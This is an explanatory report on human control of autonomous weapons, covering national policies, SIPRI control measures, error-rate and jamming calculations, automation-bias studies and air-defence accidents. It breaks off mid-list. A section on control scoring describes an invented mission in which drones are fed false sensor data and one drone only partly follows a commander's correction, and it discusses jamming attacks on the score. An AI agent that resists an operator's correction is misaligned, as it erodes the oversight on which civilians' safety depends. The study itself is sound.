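Britain states its position in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper by the Ministry of Defence. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, quotes that position as "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The paper says this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand.

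The ministry's detailed rules on AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), from November 2024. According to The Cove, the standard in JSP 936 is "appropriate human oversight". The publication covers military AI from weapons to office software. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry and requires staff to assess the ethical risks of their projects.

Britain therefore uses the campaigners' phrase, but gives it a meaning many of them would reject. If setting parameters can be enough, the commander's box and time limit might give her meaningful human control over the radar munition. Article 36 had objected to a similar position in 2013, because people set some parameters for every conceivable weapon. Britain answers that the parameters must suit the context, but its policy has no equivalent of the American definitions for deciding when they do.

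### China and Russia

In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

- they carry enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task
- nobody can terminate them once they have started
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, situations and targets
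- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, as most readers of the paper assume, hardly any weapon qualifies. An anti-personnel mine can kill, works without a human, cannot be recalled and does not distinguish soldiers from children, but it does not learn. The radar munition does not learn either, and it attacks only one type of signal. Armed forces would also have little reason to want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and develops in ways nobody expects.

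China's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The radar munition fails this test because nobody can contact it, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the Chinese paper. The same is true of many weapons that people cannot recall after launch. The paper is a diplomatic proposal, and China has published no rules for its own commanders comparable to the American directive.

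Russia accepts that people should be able to intervene in the operation of these weapons, but holds that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. These need not include direct control by an operator. Russia has also objected that the term "meaningful human control" has no basis in law and politicises the discussion. In Russia's view, the radar munition would be acceptable if the state using it considered the box and time limit a sufficient form of control.

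### NATO and the Political Declaration

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The principle on responsibility, which The Cove quotes, calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Its wording closely follows the American AI principles of February 2020. The principle applies to AI in general, including supply planning as well as weapons, and does not mention judgement over the use of force. The principles are a political commitment that each member carries out through its own rules.

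The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It is not legally binding. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agree that their personnel should use appropriate care, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and that it should be possible to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this passage from the final text of November 2023.

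| Rules | Key phrase | When must a human act? | Who approves? | Exceptions | Are reviews published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (internal policy) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | No fixed moment; planning and launch can count | Three senior officials, twice | Semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defence against objects, some non-lethal weapons; urgent waiver | No |
| Britain (internal policy) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | When setting parameters or during live supervision | Officials within the ministry | None listed | No |
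| China (UN proposal) | "Always under human control", for acceptable weapons | People must be able to suspend the weapon at any time | Not specified | The ban covers only weapons with all five features | No |
| Russia (stated position) | Each state chooses its forms of control | Each state decides | Each state | Each state decides | No |
| NATO (political commitment) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Not specified | Each member | None listed | Left to members |
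| Political Declaration (political commitment) | "Appropriate care" | Not specified | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | None listed | Not required |

Only China's category of acceptable weapons clearly requires that someone be able to stop the radar munition after launch, and there is no public evidence that Chinese forces apply this requirement. The American rules are weaker on this point but require engineers and officers to take far more steps, some of which could reveal that the munition confuses a radar truck with something else.

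## How is human control designed into a weapon?

The American directive requires engineers to build weapons that allow appropriate human judgement, but leaves most of the design choices open. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin and others for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, turns the general requirement into practical measures. An autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The report recommends control measures that reduce this uncertainty or compensate for it. The user should be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place of use, and should have real influence over each attack.

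Measures for human control fall into three types: limits on the weapon, limits on its environment, and human supervision. They came out of a 2019 workshop where experts worked through fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air. The experts disagreed about whether better technology could one day overcome the legal problems, but both sides accepted all three types as a minimum.

### Limits on the weapon

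A target profile is the description that a weapon's software compares with what its sensors detect. It can combine heat, weight, speed, radio emissions and appearance. A narrow profile excludes more objects, but it can't show whether an object is a lawful target at that moment. For example, a profile of a pickup truck can match a farmer's truck as well as a soldier's. Programmers can also add a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other places where they expect civilians.

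Limits on area and time keep the weapon close to the conditions the commander studied. A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a mistake. The radar munition has one warhead, so it can strike only once, but a drone with four missiles could make the same mistake four times unless it needs a person's permission to fire again after each shot.

A fail-safe makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself when it malfunctions or goes beyond its limits. Each option has a drawback. A munition that destroys itself over a village may injure people below, and the enemy may capture one that lands.

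SIPRI doubts that limits on the weapon alone can ensure lawful use in most combat. The radar munition could stay within all these limits and still hit a bus that had stopped beside the truck.

### Limits on the environment

Armed forces can also try to keep civilians away. At sea and in the air they can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land they can put up barriers and signs. They fenced and marked minefields for decades, but SIPRI notes that this failed to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

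The commander of the radar munition has fewer options because the enemy holds the countryside she wants to search. She can't put up a roadblock there, and a public warning would also alert the radar crew. She can still choose a box without a road, or wait for an hour when the road is usually empty.

### Supervision

Supervision requires a sensor that shows the target and its surroundings, a radio link that can carry the picture, a display that the operator can understand, and a working abort command. It also takes time, and delays on the link can range from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose the munition's dive takes 15 seconds, the picture arrives 3 seconds late, and the abort command takes another 3 seconds to reach the munition. The operator has at most 9 seconds to notice a bus near the target, decide whether to abort, and press the button.

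Supervision also takes people. SIPRI cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run uncrewed vehicles safely:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ᵥ is the number of vehicles, *N*ₚ is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One munition with one payload would need three people, and fifty such munitions would need 101. An armed force that buys munitions to save personnel is unlikely to staff them at this rate, so even if every munition has an abort button, there may not be someone watching every picture.

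SIPRI recommends displays that help the operator understand the wider situation and show how accurate the information is likely to be. Good displays may reduce automation bias but can't be relied on to remove it.

The three kinds of control can partly replace one another. If the enemy can jam the link, the weapon needs tighter limits on its targets, area and time. If civilians move through the area unpredictably, it needs closer supervision. SIPRI expects most situations to require all three kinds. It makes a narrow exception to the need for live supervision when the weapon attacks objects and the other limits reliably protect civilians in that place. It thinks weapons that target people are likely to need close human involvement in all circumstances.

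### How the search area changes the risk

A hypothetical example shows how much a limit on area can achieve. Suppose enemy crews start switching off their radars, so the manufacturer adds a camera and image-recognition software to help the munition find the radar trucks anyway. The software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a radar truck 1% of the time. There are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the munition attacks the first object it identifies as a radar truck.

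If *p* is the chance that a munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target, and *n* is the number of civilian vehicles it passes before it meets a real target, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 1%. If the munition searches 40 square kilometres and passes 200 civilian vehicles, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it searches 2 square kilometres and passes 10, the chance is about 10%.

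| Area searched | Civilian vehicles passed | Chance of a false match at a 1% error rate | At a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km² | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 km² | 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 40 km² | 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 100 km² | 500 | 99% | 39% |

With an error rate of 1%, the munition would reach the radar truck only about 13% of the time over 40 square kilometres. The commander therefore has a military reason to shrink the box as well as a humanitarian one, but her staff must first find out more precisely where the truck is. To bring the risk of a mistaken strike down to 10% without shrinking the box, engineers would have to cut the error rate twentyfold, to 0.05%.

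Errors often share a cause, but the formula assumes they are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle does not change the chance of a mistake about the next. Suppose the software works perfectly on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day low sun raises its error rate to 10%. The average error rate is still 1%. Over many days, the average risk of a false match in a 40-square-kilometre search is only about 10%, but on the bad day a false match is almost certain, and every munition launched that day has the same fault. Shrinking the search area to 2 square kilometres also helps much less than the formula implies, because the risk on the bad day is still about 65%.

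The example also assumes that vehicles are evenly spread. If the small box contains a market with 100 vehicles, the risk is 63% rather than 10%. A munition that circles for two hours may pass the same vehicles several times, and new ones may arrive. Enemy crews will also choose where to park, and may hide among civilian lorries or build decoys.

The calculation also leaves out cases like the bus, where the munition matches the right target but civilians are beside it.

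### Who decides at each stage

People make these choices over several years and in different offices. SIPRI uses a sequence that the UN expert group set out in 2018, running from early study to the period after use. For the radar munition, the decisions might fall like this:

| Stage | Who decides | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Study and specification | Ministry and procurement staff, with lawyers | The highest acceptable error rate; whether the munition must have a radio link |
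| Research and development | Engineers, with legal advice | Training images, how close a match must be, what the fail-safe does |
| Acquisition | Testers, trial users and legal reviewers | Whether the munition meets the specification, and where forces may use it |
| Deployment | Senior commanders and trainers | Crew training, rules of engagement, standing limits on area and time |
| Use | The commander and any operator | The box, the time limit, the launch, and an abort if there is a link |
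| After use | Staff who assess strikes, and engineers | Whether to update, restrict or retire the munition |

A good specification sets conditions that testers can check, such as no more than one false match per 2,000 civilian vehicles, over farmland, in daylight, rather than just "high accuracy". *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, uses a checklist by Boutin and Woodcock that could guide this work. The checklist requires, among other things, that people understand how the system interacts with its surroundings, can monitor its reliability, and define and validate its targets, restrictions and rules of use. The paper concludes that standard army procedures already give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control.

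Engineers choose the images used to train the software. If their pictures of radar trucks come from parades, the software may fail to recognise a muddy truck under a camouflage net. If their civilian pictures include few crane lorries, it may mistake a folded crane for a folded antenna. Engineers also set the match threshold, the score above which the munition attacks. Raising it might cut false matches from 1% to 0.1% but cause the munition to miss half the real trucks. The threshold therefore balances civilian risk against military success, but a programmer may end up choosing it if the specification doesn't set it.

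The commander cannot see most of these design choices at launch but has to work with them, and she needs to know at least where the munition has failed in tests. SIPRI insists that human involvement at earlier stages is no substitute for control measures at the point of use.

After each strike, engineers should learn what the munition hit and correct faults. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects practices suggested by 47 military, legal, technical and other specialists in a project led by Ingvild Bode. The practices include regular feedback from users to developers, continued testing after deployment, and retiring systems that no longer perform as intended. The paper uses a nine-stage life cycle, with testing, monitoring and software updates throughout. The suggestions are expert opinion, and the project has not tested whether armed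 forces that follow them make fewer mistakes.

An update can also create a new fault, as with the retrained munition that sometimes reacted to a weather radar. Engineers therefore have to test the fix, repeat the old tests, record which version each munition carries, and keep a way to restore the previous version.

Updates can also loosen limits. If a two-hour limit exists only in software, an update can extend it to nine hours overnight. A physical limit, such as a small fuel tank, is harder to change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related problem, how a state could convince its rivals that built-in constraints will stop it from using certain weapons for a first strike. Limits on where a weapon can operate might help, but rivals would need assurance that the state could not remove them or secretly build replacement weapons without them.

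### What tests can show

Tests can prove that a weapon has a fault, but an error-free test shows only that the error rate is probably below some limit. Suppose a munition passes 299 civilian vehicles on a test range without mistaking any of them for a target. A munition with a 1% error rate would do this only about 5% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%. They would need about 6,000 passes without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.05%.

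These figures apply only if the test vehicles and conditions resemble those in the war. If the range has no crane lorries and the battlefield has many, testers learn nothing from even 6,000 perfect passes about how the munition will respond to a crane lorry. Repeated flights past the same thirty vehicles also provide far less evidence than flights past thousands of different ones. Simulation can add snow, smoke and dusk cheaply, but mostly in combinations that engineers have thought of, and an enemy looks for the ones they haven't. SIPRI concludes that complete predictability is technically impossible because engineers cannot foresee a weapon's behaviour in every situation.

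Some limits are easier to test than target recognition. Testers can check directly whether the munition destroys itself after two hours, since this depends very little on what is on the ground below. The limit on area is less certain, because the munition must calculate its own position. If the enemy interferes with satellite navigation, the munition may drift out of the permitted area while its software still places it inside. These differences are a reason to rely more on short flight times and less on complex recognition software when conditions are unfamiliar.

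Armed forces also need to hold user trials, in which operators work with the weapon in realistic conditions, before adopting it. A trial can show that a display is confusing or that nine seconds is too short for operators, while engineers can still change the design. Combat may still be faster and more stressful than the trial.

### When the radio link fails

A supervised weapon needs a rule for what happens when the operator loses contact. Suppose an operator must confirm each match the camera-equipped munition makes, and rejects nine out of ten false ones. This cuts the effective error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk in the 40-square-kilometre search from 87% to 18%. If the enemy jams the link and the munition continues without confirmation, the risk returns to 87%.

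If a munition aborts when jamming cuts its link, the enemy can protect every radar with a jammer. The munition can circle in case the link comes back, but it will eventually run out of fuel or time and must then either give up or attack without permission. Engineers have to build this choice in before launch, because nobody can send a new instruction once the link is gone.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that some companies and countries are turning to limited autonomy as a backup for when electronic warfare interferes with human control. The enemy therefore partly determines whether such a weapon is remotely controlled or autonomous.

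Intermediate designs reduce the problem by letting the munition continue only against a truck that the operator had already confirmed, or only in a part of the box without roads. The confirmed truck would still be the right target a minute later, but the operator could no longer see a bus pull up beside it. SIPRI advises planners to expect jamming and rely more on target limits and fail-safes. Reviewers should therefore ask whether a munition that may act alone after losing its link would be acceptable with no supervision at all.

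*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may be out of contact while operating alongside allied forces' systems. If one ally's munitions abort when jammed and another's keep searching, a commander who expects them all to abort may send her troops into danger.

### Can control be scored?

Some researchers want to replace the question of whether a weapon is under human control with a number. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a "Control Quality Score" for military AI agents, systems that interpret orders in ordinary language and plan their own steps. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines six measurements:

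- how closely the agent's interpretation of an order matches the intended meaning
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction
- how far its assessments differ from the operator's
- how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains
- how recently it and the operator exchanged an update
- what share of a group of agents still responds and behaves consistently

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for one very low score. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they go into a safe state and stop acting on their own.

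Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, which triggers the restrictions. The commander resets that drone's assessments, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

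The scenario shows how the score is meant to work but isn't evidence that it would work in combat. Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements need calibration and that operators may struggle with the extra workload. The score also depends heavily on the choice of scale. The drone's 40% response counts as 0.67 because the target is apparently 60%, whereas other steps appear to use a target of 100%. With a target of 100% throughout, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40, on the edge of a level at which the drones need explicit permission for every action.

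An enemy could also attack the score. One of its six measurements is the time since the last update, so jamming alone would eventually push the score to zero and force the drones into their safe state. Sahoo calls this kind of attack "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding and varying the thresholds, but that would not help against a jammer that blocks every update.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score a state's control over a cyber weapon as a weighted average of five factors: whether the state can override the weapon (30%), understands it (25%), can predict its actions (25%), has time to intervene (10%), and can audit it afterwards (10%). The pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian, from 0.28 for a certainly military target to 0.98 for a certainly civilian one. It also depends on an assumed minimum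 ratio of military advantage to harm, which they set at 15 and which no court has adopted.

Because the formula averages scores, high scores on some qualities can offset zeros on others. The original radar munition scores zero on three qualities because nobody can abort it, it leaves no log, and it strikes as soon as it finds a match. Perfect scores for understanding and prediction would still give it 0.5, enough to pass even if its most doubtful target had a 30% chance of being civilian. Nayak and colleagues therefore also require a separate check on each quality, which the munition would fail because nobody can abort it.

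Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, all below the pass mark of 0.875 for a target with an 85% chance of being civilian. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91 and passed. They then had three separate runs of a language model rate the same cases using the same criteria. The real operations scored even lower, and the hypothetical system failed with scores of 0.80 to 0.82. Nayak and colleagues accept that this leaves open whether any usable system could pass. They chose the scoring weights themselves; they had designed a panel of human experts to set the weights but did not convene it.

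## Does an operator who can intervene really control the weapon?

An abort button protects civilians only if the operator notices that the weapon is about to hit the wrong thing and presses the button in time. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. Suppose the radar munition has a video link. Its operator would make this error if he overlooked the bus because nothing on the screen flagged it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the machine, as the operator would if he approved a crane lorry because the software labelled it a radar truck.

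### Early experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better than those with it. A plausible explanation is that students with the computer paid less attention to their instruments.

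Adding a second person may not help. In a separate study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems. So requiring two people to approve each strike could achieve little if both rely on the same screen.

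Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some pilots more accountable during the experiment did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had not been there, so an operator who sincerely reports having checked a target may be mistaken.

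An early military experiment used a task close to that of the radar munition. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that could circle until an operator redirected it, for example to an air-defence launcher that had just started transmitting. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then asked them to choose missiles for new targets using paper mock-ups of a display. One version showed only the data, while the other also highlighted suggested solutions. More automation did not necessarily improve the students' decisions, and the experiment revealed a potential for automation bias, so the designers kept automation of this decision to a minimum.

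### Following an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

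The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The participants also did little better than guessing in practice. They got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how much harm this does.

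*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In two simulated drone-strike experiments, 135 and 423 participants who were not military specialists saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

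When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%, respectively. They were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they did not treat the decision as a game. But the symbol had disappeared by the time they had to decide, so they could not check the robot's claim. The result is therefore more relevant to an operator with a doubtful memory or a blurred picture than to one who can look again.

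### Military cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide the closest evidence on future officers. In May 2025, they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier nine-country survey.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

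Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and the public sample had answered three years earlier. Cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. Adjusting for practice scores makes recognition skill a less likely explanation, though five practice aircraft are a rough measure of it.

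Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. They call this algorithm aversion, which means trusting a machine less than it deserves. The 45% figure is probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as we would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer would then have counted as rejecting correct advice.

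Advice can also influence decisions that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked more than once. But the cadets showed no sign of resisting a robot's advice more than a person's.

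### From the laboratory to a real weapon

None of these experiments studied experienced operators approving real strikes. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military target identification and recommend repeating the work with trained personnel. Cadets are a better comparison than the general public, but a 12-minute survey taken for a little course credit cannot reproduce the conditions of a night shift under fire.

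The experiments could underestimate the problem. Their advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a real system might be right in 95 cases out of 100, so an operator could learn to trust it before its first serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But real operators may have other sensors, colleagues and more time, which could help them catch errors. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of what a particular crew would do.

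### Two accidents in air defence

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a transponder code that airliners use. The crew had to identify the aircraft themselves, and they believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues describe this less exactly, writing that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

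The crew could have checked the plane's altitude again, but they had to compare successive readings to see whether it was climbing. They also radioed the plane and got no answer. About seven minutes passed between take-off and the missile launch, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats during that time. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and cited stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data. Arkin uses this distortion, called "scenario fulfilment", as an argument for machines.

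During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The main check available to the Patriot crew was an electronic signal that friendly aircraft send when queried, and the Tornado did not send one.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (Huelss, 2019) quotes the British inquiry's finding that Patriot crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The inquiry also thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's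 flight path was changing. The crew were cleared of wrongdoing because they had followed procedures. Huelss takes this as a sign of what armed forces had come to accept as adequate control.

The F/A-18 was shot down after a Patriot system mistook it for a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as cascades of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings made that error more likely to lead to a launch.

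A rule that a human must approve each launch would not have prevented the *Vincennes* or Tornado accidents, because people made the decision to fire in both. The *Vincennes* crew needed to give more weight to their instruments, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a reason to doubt theirs and time to act on that doubt.

### When proposals arrive faster than checks

Even an operator with perfect judgement can have too many targets to check. In a hypothetical example, decision-support software proposes a target every 10 seconds, and properly checking each one takes 25 seconds. In an hour, the software proposes 360 targets and one operator can check 144, or 40%. The operator has to approve the other 216 without checking them, refuse them or leave them waiting.

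Suppose 5% of the proposals, or 18 an hour, are wrong. If the operator approves everything he can't check, he will catch about seven of the errors on average, even if his checks are perfect, and about 11 will get through. If he refuses the unchecked proposals, he prevents unchecked strikes, but the commander loses 60% of the proposed targets and may press him to work faster. If he leaves them waiting, a proposal that arrives at the end of the first hour will wait 90 minutes for its check. By then, a targeted radar truck may have left, or a bus may have stopped beside it.

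He could instead look at every proposal for 10 seconds. This would be better only if a 10-second look caught more than 40% of the errors that a full check would catch. Press reports from recent wars describe approvals that took only seconds, though some of these reports are disputed.

Three operators could check every proposal, each working about 83% of the time, but they would fall behind if proposals came in bursts. Slowing the software to one proposal every 30 seconds would let a single operator keep up. Staff could also send the operator only the riskiest proposals, such as those near houses, but he would then depend on the software or other staff to recognise the risk.

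### What can help

Better displays are an obvious remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that cockpit interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It concludes that no single design approach is perfect and recommends standards for how well users must understand a system. For the radar munition, a useful display would show the unprocessed picture and its age next to the software's label, so that the operator can check the label against the picture.

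Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they receive advice, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. Yet their own participants committed to an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first probably helps more when people have good evidence of their own.

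Operators would still make errors without the machine. Participants in the two drone experiments were wrong in 28% and 35% of cases before they heard any advice. Suppose someone who is right 72% of the time works with a machine that is right 90% of the time, and gives way in 58% of disagreements. If their errors are independent, the person's final answers will be right about 82% of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Deferring this often did harm when the robot's advice was random, but it would improve accuracy here, and deferring more often would improve it further.

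A person and a machine together can do better than either alone, as Amoroso and Tamburrini hope, but only if the person can tell which of the machine's answers are wrong. An operator who overrules the machine at random makes the results worse.

### When is a veto real?

To stop a wrongful strike with a veto, the operator must look at the proposal, have information that reveals the error, be willing to overrule the software, and send the abort command in time. In another constructed example, the chances of these steps are 40%, 80%, 70% and 90%, each given that the earlier ones have happened. Their product, about 20%, is the operator's chance of stopping a wrongful strike. A perfect radio link would raise it only to 22%, while enough staff to check every proposal would raise it to 50%.

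The weakest condition will differ between weapons. A Patriot crew may see every track but have no independent evidence about what it is. An operator of decision-support software may have excellent pictures but no time to look at them. An operator's willingness to overrule the software depends partly on the organisation. If his superiors punish delays, or his training taught him to trust the system, he has less freedom to refuse than the controls technically give him. He may still be blamed if the strike goes wrong, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

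Armed forces could measure the combined effect before using a weapon. They could mix known errors into long runs of correct proposals, at the speed they expect in combat, and count how many of the errors operators stop. They should also count how many correct proposals operators refuse. For the radar munition, the trial would need to include buses that arrive late, crane lorries and poor pictures, and give operators no more than the nine seconds that the dive and radio delays leave them. If operators stopped few of the errors, reviewers should assess the munition as if it had no abort button.

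## How can military practice set a norm without public debate?

In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and the inquiry cleared the battery's crew because they had followed procedure. That procedure already set a standard for how long a crew should deliberate and how far it should trust its computer, although diplomats did not begin to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN until 2014. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations, argue that armed forces set standards of human control through the way they develop, test and use weapons, and that public debate often comes later and starts from those standards.

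### Norms as the outcome of argument

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) criticise constructivism, which holds that shared ideas, as well as power and wealth, shape what states do. Constructivists of the late 1990s described how campaigners persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard, a path that the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons tries to follow. From the mid-2000s, other constructivists, including the political scientist Antje Wiener, found this account too simple, because states continue to dispute what a norm means after accepting it.

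Bode and Huelss think this correction does not go far enough, because both groups of scholars still look for norms in public debate. In both accounts, people argue about a standard and soldiers then apply or break it. Scholars have studied closely how states came to condemn nuclear and chemical weapons after using them in the world wars, but have paid less attention to how particular uses first came to seem proper to the people who used them.

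Bode and Huelss study practices, meaning patterned actions in a social context. For a weapon, these include designing and testing it, training crews, and using it in combat. They argue that practice creates norms as well as public argument does, and that researchers who look only at diplomatic meetings will miss the norms that come from practice.

### Two kinds of norm

A norm is commonly defined as a standard of right and wrong. Bode and Huelss define it more broadly, as a standard of what is appropriate, because people inside an organisation can also judge an action by whether it works. This lets them distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right, from procedural norms, which concern the suitable way to do a job.

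Each kind belongs mainly to its own sphere. In the "legal-public" sphere, people judge the use of force by standards such as human rights, accountability and transparency. In the "procedural-organisational" sphere, members of an armed force judge it by efficiency, discipline, obedience to orders and success against the enemy.

The same action can meet one sphere's standards and fail the other's. Suppose the radar munition has a video link, and its operator approves a match after three seconds, as his instructors taught him. His unit may think he did his job well, while the families of the bus passengers think he should have looked at the road. The two spheres can also agree, for example on a weapon that keeps a country's own soldiers out of danger, which is useful to the army and popular with voters.

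Bode and Huelss take their idea of procedural norms from Wiener, who distinguishes three types of norm by how general or specific they are and how much people dispute them on ethical grounds. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Type of norm | General? | Specific? | Ethical dispute? | Example for the radar munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental norm | More | Less | More | Attackers must protect civilians |
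| Organising principle | Medium | Medium | Medium | A person must exercise judgement over each attack |
| Standardised procedure | Less | More | Less | The operator has nine seconds to abort the dive |

In Wiener's hierarchy of norms, the lower types put the fundamental norms into effect. Bode and Huelss want scholars to also examine how procedures shape what the fundamental norm means. They reject the assumption that a procedure has little moral content because few people argue about it. A nine-second limit, for example, largely determines whether anyone will notice the bus, even though it looks like a technical detail.

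### How a routine becomes a standard

The theory is easiest to follow as a sequence of steps. In this constructed example, an army uses radar munitions that wait for an operator's approval:

1. Designers and users look for speed or efficiency. Enemy radar crews have learned to drive off quickly, so one brigade lets operators approve a match without first checking the map for roads.
2. People repeat this way of working. It destroys more radars, and other brigades copy it.
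3. It becomes the proper way to do the job. Instructors teach it, and a sergeant reprimands an operator who stops to check the map.
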